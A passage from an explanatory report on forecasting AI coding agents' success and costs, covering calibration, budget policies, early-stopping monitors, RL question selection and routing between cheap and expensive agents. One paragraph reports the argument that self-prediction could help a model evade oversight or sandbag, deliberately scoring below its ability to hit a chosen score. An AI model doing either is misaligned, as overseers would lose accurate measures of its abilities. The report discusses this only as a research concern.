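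The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected show the same pattern. DeepSWE-Preview, an open coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% in five, compared with the 88% the formula gives for five. Huang's replay also used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop. A user with a real bug usually doesn't have such tests and, without a reliable check, can't tell which of the four attempts to keep.

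A predictor might give a task a 0.5 chance of success because the agent solves it about half the time, or because the agent either always or never solves it and the predictor can't distinguish these two possibilities. The estimate for the first attempt is the same in both cases, but after a failure, a second attempt has a 50% chance in the first case and none in the second. Anyone planning retries therefore needs to know how uncertain the probability is, as well as its average. Since most tasks in the repeated-run experiments ended the same way every time, one failure should usually lower the estimate a lot, but not to zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a record with no successes doesn't prove that success is impossible. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail four times in a row 41% of the time.

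### When a prediction isn't worth having

The value of a prediction is how much more the user gains by following it than by acting without it. In the earlier example, a success is worth $40, a run costs $4 and a failure does $6 of harm. Suppose half the tasks have a success probability of 0.7 and half have 0.1. Without predictions, the best policy is to run everything, for an average gain of $8.40 per task. A predictor that identifies the two groups lets the user skip the harder tasks, which lose $5.40 per run on average. This raises the average gain to $11.10 per task, so the predictions are worth $2.70 per task.

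If the hard tasks had a success probability of 0.3, they would still exceed the threshold of 0.217. The user would run every task with or without the predictor, so its predictions would be worth nothing, however well they ranked the tasks. The same is true when runs are very cheap. If a run costs $0.40 and a failure does no harm, the threshold is 0.01, and few realistic estimates will be lower than that. Predictions can still help users who can't afford to run everything, because they must choose among tasks that are all worth attempting.

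Following a bad prediction can be worse than having none. If an agent succeeds on 15% of tasks and the threshold for running one is 0.217, someone who knows only the base rate will skip every task and lose nothing, while someone who believes estimates of 0.73 will run them all and lose $3.10 per run.

Making the prediction also costs money. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, agents explored a project before forecasting how many tokens they would need to fix an issue. Exploring used less than 6% as many tokens as the task itself for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than twice as many for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. If forecasting success used a similar share of tokens, a forecast for a $4 run would cost less than $0.24 with GPT-5.2 and more than $8 with the two older Sonnet models. A forecast with a benefit of $2.70 would then clearly be worth buying with GPT-5.2,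 but not with those two models.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues used their $1 contracts to test how well language models decide for themselves whether to attempt a task. Each model received nine offers in sequence, each for a short Python task. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1, so accepting was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 0.5. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It had access to all its earlier offers, decisions and results.

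The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model could solve and 193 that none could. Nine offers can combine solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and each model worked through one sequence for each order. This made exactly half the tasks solvable at every position. A model that accepted everything, or declined everything, would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect predictor would earn $0.50 per offer. Because the same tasks were solvable for nearly every model, a good sense of general difficulty would have been enough to do well. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit those models.)

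Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more selective. By the fifth offer it accepted about half the time, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's estimates and acceptance rate hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. At the ninth offer, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%.

To test whether the models acted on their own estimates, the researchers grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far and found the cut-off in the estimates that best separated accepted offers from declined ones in each group. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. This is good evidence that the models' decisions were related to their stated estimates, although some cut-off would also fit a model that accepted almost every offer, whatever its estimates were.

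The researchers also worked out how much each model seemed to value money. If $u(w)$ is the value of having earned $w$ dollars and $p_T$ is the cut-off, a model whose estimate equals the cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

They found that $u$ always rose with earnings, as it should for a rational decision-maker. But any cut-off between 0 and 1 guarantees this result, so it adds no evidence beyond the cut-offs themselves. They also found that the models were risk-averse and wanted better than even odds before accepting. This explains how a small fall in Sonnet 3.5's estimates could greatly reduce the number of offers it accepted. The caution may have come partly from the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

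All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers switched hidden reasoning off, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current models would choose. But it shows that a model can apply a threshold consistently and still choose badly if its estimates are too high.

Barkan and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to predict its own success also matters for safety. A failed action in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can tell in advance which actions will fail is more useful to an attacker. The same ability would help a misaligned model evade oversight. Some models might also sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below their real ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, a model has to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would fail some questions on purpose and others by mistake, so it would score lower than it intended, perhaps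 suspiciously low. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge limited these risks in the models they tested, but that self-knowledge could improve quickly. Training a model to make better forecasts for its users could therefore also make it more capable of causing harm.

### Forecasting what a run will cost

The threshold also depends on the cost of the run, which nobody knows exactly beforehand. The right figure to use is the mean cost, and it can be far above the typical one. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that coding-agent sessions cost $0.61 at the median but $9.70 on average, because one session in a hundred cost $178 or more. With a $40 success and $6 of harm, the median cost would give a threshold of 0.14 and the mean a threshold of 0.34. (The longest sessions probably also did more valuable work, so a single value for success is a simplification.)

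Agents' forecasts of their own token use give only a rough idea of the cost. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* had eight models make three forecasts for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39. Token use is hard to forecast partly because it varies by chance from run to run. The most expensive of four runs on a task used, on average, about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many as others. Human difficulty ratings also predicted token use only weakly. Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates, so a user who assumes an average cost for every task will underestimate the cost of the ones most likely to fail.

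The cost forecasts were too low, and success forecasts are usually too high, so both errors make a run look better than it is. In the $40 example, the error in the success forecast matters much more, because forecasting a cost of $2 instead of $4 lowers the threshold by only 4 percentage points, while success forecasts are often more than 30 points too high. Cost forecasts matter more when a run costs nearly as much as a success is worth.

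A trained forecaster doesn't help much before the run either. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained one on recorded runs by six models on four benchmarks and compared it with four other methods, including the agent's own forecast. Its average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best other method in each comparison before the run, but 27.8% smaller once the run was under way and it could see what each call had used. Agents were also too sure of their forecasts. GPT-5.4 gave ranges that should have contained the true total 90% of the time, but they contained it 53% of the time, compared with 82% for the trained forecaster's ranges.

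A cheap trial run predicts a task's cost much better than data from other tasks does. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, with various descriptions and three levels of reasoning effort. Predicting a new task's cost from the other four gave a median error of 161%. After one low-effort run, which cost $0.11, the error fell to 36%. But that run was a complete attempt, and the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the user would usually already have a solution. The method is more useful for budgeting work that an agent will repeat many times. Smékal also found that shortening a full description to a brief user story raised the cost by about 30%, so a forecast made for one description may not hold for another.

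### Bounds on the length of a run

A user may care more about whether the agent can finish within a fixed budget than about the expected cost. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, proposes dividing the information needed to find a solution by the information gained per action, then multiplying by the cost of an action. If the result is more than the budget, the agent shouldn't start. However, the method was tested only on toy problems, such as colouring the points of a small graph so that no two connected points match. In that test, the predicted number of steps was just the number of points, which is the minimum any method would need. The formal definition of the information needed is also doubtful. It measures uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen candidate is a solution. That uncertainty is close to zero when solutions are very rare, so the hardest searches would appear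 to need the least information.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) uses past runs to set a limit on the number of steps before each task, aiming for 90% of tasks to finish within it. If a run goes over its limit, the method raises later limits. If a run stays within its limit, the method lowers later limits by a ninth as much. These adjustments balance when one run in ten goes over. To save compute, the method follows only a random selection of runs and gives each more weight. For example, if it follows one run in five, each limit that turns out too low counts five times.

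In a test on recorded runs of coding agents, the method could use an average of 15 steps per task to check its limits.

| Method | Runs within the limit (target 90%) | Average limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 81.7% | 80 steps |
| Simpler correction | 97.4% | 258 steps |
| New method | 89.5% | 113 steps |

The new method came closest to the target without setting very high limits. But its guarantee applies to the average over many tasks, so the limits could still be too low for some kinds of task and too high for others.

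Lotan and colleagues describe these limits as bounds on the time to success, but the coding data recorded only the length of each run, successful or not. If an agent can never solve 30% of its tasks, no limit is long enough for it to succeed on 90% of them, even though nearly all its runs may end within 113 steps. The user can work out how much money is at risk from a limit on run length, but needs a separate estimate of the chance of success to decide whether to start.

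## How much compute do the predictions save in practice?

Much of the evidence on savings comes from replays, in which researchers use recorded runs to calculate how much a different policy would have cost and how many tasks it would have solved. In these replays, good estimates of task difficulty saved a lot when the budget was too small to cover every task. Routing tasks between cheap and expensive agents also cut costs, but simple rules that make no predictions did about as well.

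### Solving the most tasks on a fixed budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated a user who has 500 SWE-bench tasks and too few tokens to attempt them all. They used ten recorded runs per task from each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. At each step, a policy picks a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracts the tokens it used from the user's budget. If the run succeeded, the task leaves the list. Otherwise, the policy can pick it again. The score is the number of tasks solved when the tokens run out.

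The simplest policy takes the tasks in turn. The better ones are based on the idea that tasks that are easy for one model are probably easy for another. This was largely true here, as the two models' success rates on the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86. To choose tasks for Qwen, the policy uses a fixed ranking based on Laguna's success rate on each task divided by the average number of tokens Qwen uses on it, starting with the highest value.

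Thompson sampling uses the same information but keeps learning. It represents what is known about each task as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success probability between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the curve's shape, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The method has four steps:

1. Give each task a starting curve, or prior, based on the other model's runs. If that model succeeded in $s$ of $n$ runs, set $\alpha = 1 + \lambda s$ and $\beta = 1 + \lambda(n-s)$. The number $\lambda$ is the weight of a borrowed result, and here it was 1, the same as for the agent's own results.
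2. Draw one random success probability from the curve of each unsolved task.
3. Divide each draw by the task's average cost, and run the task with the highest value.
4. If the run succeeds, remove the task. If it fails, add 1 to the task's $\beta$ and go back to step 2.

Suppose the other model solved task A in seven of ten runs and task B in three of ten. A starts with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 4$, a mean of 0.67, and B starts with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 8$, a mean of 0.33. A run uses 100,000 tokens on A and 30,000 on B. If the policy draws 0.71 for A and 0.30 for B, A would yield 7.1 successes per million tokens and B would yield 10, so the policy runs B. If B fails, its $\beta$ rises to 9 and its mean falls to 0.31. Because the draws are random, the policy sometimes tries a task with a poor record, which can show whether the record is misleading.

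| Policy for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Tasks solved with 2 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Tasks in turn | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling, prior from Laguna | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking from Laguna | 166.6 |
| Knows Qwen's own success rate on every task | 172.9 |

Both policies that borrowed Laguna's results solved about three times as many tasks as attempting the tasks in turn. The fixed ranking did slightly better than Thompson sampling, and did so again when the roles were reversed and Laguna had 1 million tokens (55.2 tasks against 51.9). On such small budgets, finding out where the ranking is wrong probably uses too many tokens. The gains were largest on tight budgets, as one would expect, since the order hardly matters when there are enough tokens to try every task several times.

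These numbers show what good task-level estimates could save, not what a user would save today by asking a model for its chance of success. The estimates came from about 5,000 runs of another model on the same tasks, and the budget doesn't include those runs. A user with a list of new issues has no such runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not replay a ranking based on the issues' text, and their text-based predictor had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on other data.

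The policies were also given Qwen's average token use on each task in advance, which the researchers calculated from all its recorded runs. Part of the gain almost certainly comes from this information. If an agent succeeds in half its runs, a policy that picks only certain successes can at most double the number of tasks solved, unless those tasks also use fewer tokens than average. The fixed ranking used about 12,000 tokens per solved task, while taking tasks in turn used about 38,000. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which studies how to choose an agent for a backlog of issues on a dollar budget, also reports that its method's advantage narrowed when task costs were unknown before the runs.

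Every task counts equally toward the score, so a policy scores well by solving easy tasks that take little compute. A company that gets the most value from solving its hardest issues would gain less from such a policy.

### How good a monitor would have to be

The same replay can test whether stopping runs early helps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used half of Laguna's tasks to tune the stopping rule and the other 250 to test it. After five turns, a monitor could stop the run, and only the tokens used so far counted against the budget. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but all of these differences could be due to chance. Using the monitor without choosing which tasks to run solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling and did no better than taking tasks in turn.

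The researchers simulated monitors with chosen within-task AUROCs to find out how accurate a monitor must be to help. On Laguna's runs, a monitor began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. If its errors fell mostly on the harder tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00. The real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. On a larger dataset of runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens and helped only at 25 million.

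The required accuracy is so high partly because a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded, which loses the success and wastes the tokens already used. A policy that starts with the easiest tasks also begins few runs that will fail, so a monitor can save few tokens. This would explain why the requirement is stricter on the smaller budget, which runs out before the policy reaches many hard tasks. The result is consistent with the large token savings that Lin and colleagues found in failed runs, because they did not test whether spending the saved tokens on other tasks would have solved more of them.

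### Choosing tasks to train on

Predicted success rates can also save compute when developers train a model by reinforcement learning. The most useful tasks for training are those the agent solves about half the time, whereas a user wants tasks that it will probably solve.

The reason is how the training works. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly, the training signal from an answer is

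$$\hat A = \frac{r - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

In practice, the method replaces $p$ with the share of the answers that were correct. Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every answer's score equals the average, so the signal is zero. The model learns nothing from the question, although generating the answers took as much compute as usual. The variance of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, is also zero for questions the model always or never solves, and is highest at $p = 0.5$.

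If the model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the chance that 16 attempts are all correct or all wrong is 0.003% at $p = 0.5$, 19% at $p = 0.9$ and 85% at $p = 0.99$.

Dynamic sampling, an existing remedy, has the model answer more questions than it needs and discards those whose answers all got the same result. This improves training but wastes the compute used to generate the discarded answers. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, avoided this waste by predicting each question's success rate. Their method, MoPPS, keeps a beta distribution for each question and updates it whenever the model answers that question. It draws a random success rate from each distribution, as in Thompson sampling, but picks the questions whose draws are closest to 0.5. Because the model keeps improving, MoPPS gives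 older results less weight.

The table shows the results for two small reasoning models, with accuracy averaged over five sets of maths problems.

| Choice of questions | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: answers generated | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.6% | 737,000 | 59.3% | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0% | 2,933,000 | 62.4% | 1,147,000 |
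| MoPPS | 51.8% | 737,000 | 62.2% | 287,000 |

MoPPS nearly matched dynamic sampling with a quarter as many answers. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it needed 21% as many. MoPPS needs to keep updating its difficulty estimates during training. When Qu and colleagues measured each question's difficulty only once, at the start, training went well at first and then deteriorated.

MoPPS can't learn anything about a question until the model has answered it, which is a problem when there are millions of questions. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) instead trained a small language model, the selector, to read a question and predict the standard deviation of the outcomes, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For each training question, the selector scores eight random candidates. Training uses the highest-scoring one four times out of five and a random one otherwise, so that the selector also gets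 feedback on questions it would have rejected.

The experiments covered five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Training with the selector reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps on OpenMathReasoning, which has over 3 million problems, and in 26% to 78% fewer steps on Polaris, which has about 50,000. These comparisons account for the compute used for prediction, because both methods had eight GPUs and the selector used one of them. When the same questions come up often, a record of past answers can work better than a prediction from the text. On Polaris, MoPPS, which uses such a record, saved 59% of the steps for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 43% for the selector. However, MoPPS never reached ordinary GRPO's accuracy for two of the five models.

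The savings in both studies come from single questions, mostly in mathematics. Agent runs are longer and use more compute, so skipping uninformative ones should save more, but only if a selector can predict their outcomes well enough. Mahrooghi and colleagues list multi-step tasks as future work.

### Sending tasks to a cheaper agent

Lugoloobi and colleagues' router saved money on single maths questions, but using medium reasoning for every question would have saved most of that money too. Studies from 2026 on whole coding tasks had similar results.

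Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, replayed runs by a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and a much larger one, GLM-4.7, on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They tested a router that uses the benchmark's human difficulty estimates to send easy tasks to the small model and harder ones to the large model. It used 17.9% fewer GPU-hours than running the large model on every task. They also tested a policy that makes no predictions. It starts every task on the small model and switches to the large one if the small model fails or exceeds a time limit. This policy saved 16.4% without solving fewer tasks.

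The time limit works well because the tasks that the small model can solve tend to finish quickly. A predictor only as good as the human labels would therefore save 1.5 percentage points more than a timer. A better predictor could save more, since the labels describe how long a person would need, not which tasks the small model can solve. The timer also has drawbacks that GPU-hours don't measure. Some tasks run on one model and then the other, so users wait longer. A timeout is easy to detect, but a user without good tests may not notice that the small model has finished with a wrong patch.

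In *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a small model with 7 billion parameters explores the project before a router chooses the agent. The small model writes about a page of notes with the relevant files and, if possible, a test that reproduces the bug. The system runs the test and deletes it from the notes if it doesn't fail on the unrepaired code. The router then estimates each of four larger models' chance of success from the issue's text, the small model's activations and 25 to 50 public results per model. It picks the cheapest model with an estimated chance above 30%, and that model receives the notes.

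On 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the system solved 159, compared with 158 for Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. The system cost $0.23 per solved task, 82% less than Opus's $1.27. But the router contributed little or nothing to this saving. When the team removed it and gave every task to the cheapest model along with the notes, the results were about as good.

Their analysis of public results from three benchmarks helps explain why. Between 77% and 94% of the tasks that weaker models solved were also solved by the strongest one, and no trained router reliably solved more tasks than the strongest model alone. A router can therefore save money by recognising tasks that a cheap model can handle, but it can't raise the success rate much. If the cheap model can handle almost all of the tasks that any model can solve, it is very hard to improve on using the cheap model every time.

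Evaluations of a router should also compare it with assigning tasks at random. Suppose a cheap agent solves 50% of tasks and costs $0.20 per task, while an expensive one solves 60% and costs $1.20 per task. Sending a random half of the tasks to each agent solves 55% at $0.70 per task, on average. A router with the same results saves money compared with using only the expensive agent, but its predictions do no better than random assignment.

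*SWE-Router* (2026) lets a cheap agent work for a few turns, then predicts whether it will succeed and calls a stronger model if it probably won't. The argument for waiting is that an issue's text leaves some uncertainty that no router can remove without looking at the code. The paper reports substantial savings on SWE-bench Verified compared with routers that see only the prompt. However, savings are hard to compare across studies. *TurnCost* (2026) notes that the largest savings generally come from runs of 4 to 12 steps, often outside programming. Coding agents take many more steps and process a growing transcript at each one, so these savings may not carry over to them.

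### Confidence ratings in products

In May 2025, Cognition added confidence scores to its commercial coding agent, according to the release notes for Devin (2025). The agent shows users a green, yellow or red rating of how likely it is to complete a task, first at the start of a session and again after it makes a plan. If the rating is green, it goes ahead with the plan. Otherwise, it waits for the user's approval. It can also rate many tickets in a project tracker without starting work on any of them, so a team can begin with the most promising.

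According to Devin's documentation, a green rating means the agent can handle the ticket on its own. Yellow means it has questions, and answering them will often turn the rating green. Red means the ticket is best left to a human engineer.

Cognition says its scores are "highly correlated with success" in its data, but the release notes include no figures. A high correlation would mean that green tickets succeed more often than red ones, but users need a success rate for each colour to compare the chance of success with the cost of a run.

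A team could measure these rates on its own tickets. If it accepts the agent's patches for 40 of 50 green tickets, the success rate for green is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The rate for red is harder to measure because a team that follows the advice gives those tickets to people and doesn't learn how many the agent would have solved. The team could estimate this by running the agent on a random sample of red tickets.

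Outcomes in real software work also arrive late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a user may reject work after the system has recorded it as a success, and that nobody has measured calibration under these delays. It also warns that a cheap model whose work needs repeated repair and review can cost more per accepted result than a strong one. The savings measured on benchmarks leave out this repair and review.

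### What predictions cost, and when they didn't pay

A prediction from the task's text costs almost nothing. In *Partial Routing* (2026), a routing model read each task and chose between a cheap and a more expensive coding agent. This added about $0.0001 per task on Terminal-Bench and $0.0002 per application on ViBench, where agents build whole web applications. Exploring the code can also be cheap if a small model does it. In the experiment by NS and colleagues, the small model's compute cost $1.13 for all 266 tasks, or about $0.004 per task. Predictions become expensive when a large model explores the code or when they require many earlier runs of the same tasks.

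A prediction that takes no compute to make can still waste compute by directing it to the wrong tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, measuring compute by the length of each run. This time, Thompson sampling with a prior from other models' results solved 46.1 tasks at a budget of 2 million, while a version that started with the same flat curve for every task solved 52.5. The prior came from Llama 3 models in a different scaffold, which failed 83% of their runs, compared with 52% for Qwen3-Coder. Results from weaker agents can make a task look hopeless when a stronger agent would solve it. The flat version still had the average run lengths, so it could start with tasks that had short runs and learn the rest from its own results.

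Predictions also failed to save compute in most of Mahrooghi and colleagues' experiments with Prompt Curriculum Learning, a training method that predicts each question's success rate from its text and picks questions with a predicted rate near 0.5. They tested it on the same five models and two collections of problems as their own method. In seven of the ten cases, it never reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO, which picks questions at random. Its developers might have got better results, because Mahrooghi and colleagues ran this rival method themselves and the larger collection has far more questions than the collections the method was designed for.

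This failure can happen even when the predictions are right on average. Suppose the predictor can't distinguish between several questions, half of which the model always solves and half of which it never solves. The best prediction for each is 0.5, so they all look ideal for training, but the model learns nothing from any of them. The measurements for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fit this explanation. Prompt Curriculum Learning kept the average success rate closer to 0.5 than the selector did, but it chose many more questions on which all 16 answers got the same result. The selector avoids this problem because it predicts how much the outcomes will vary and gives a low score to questions that resemble ones the model always or never solves.
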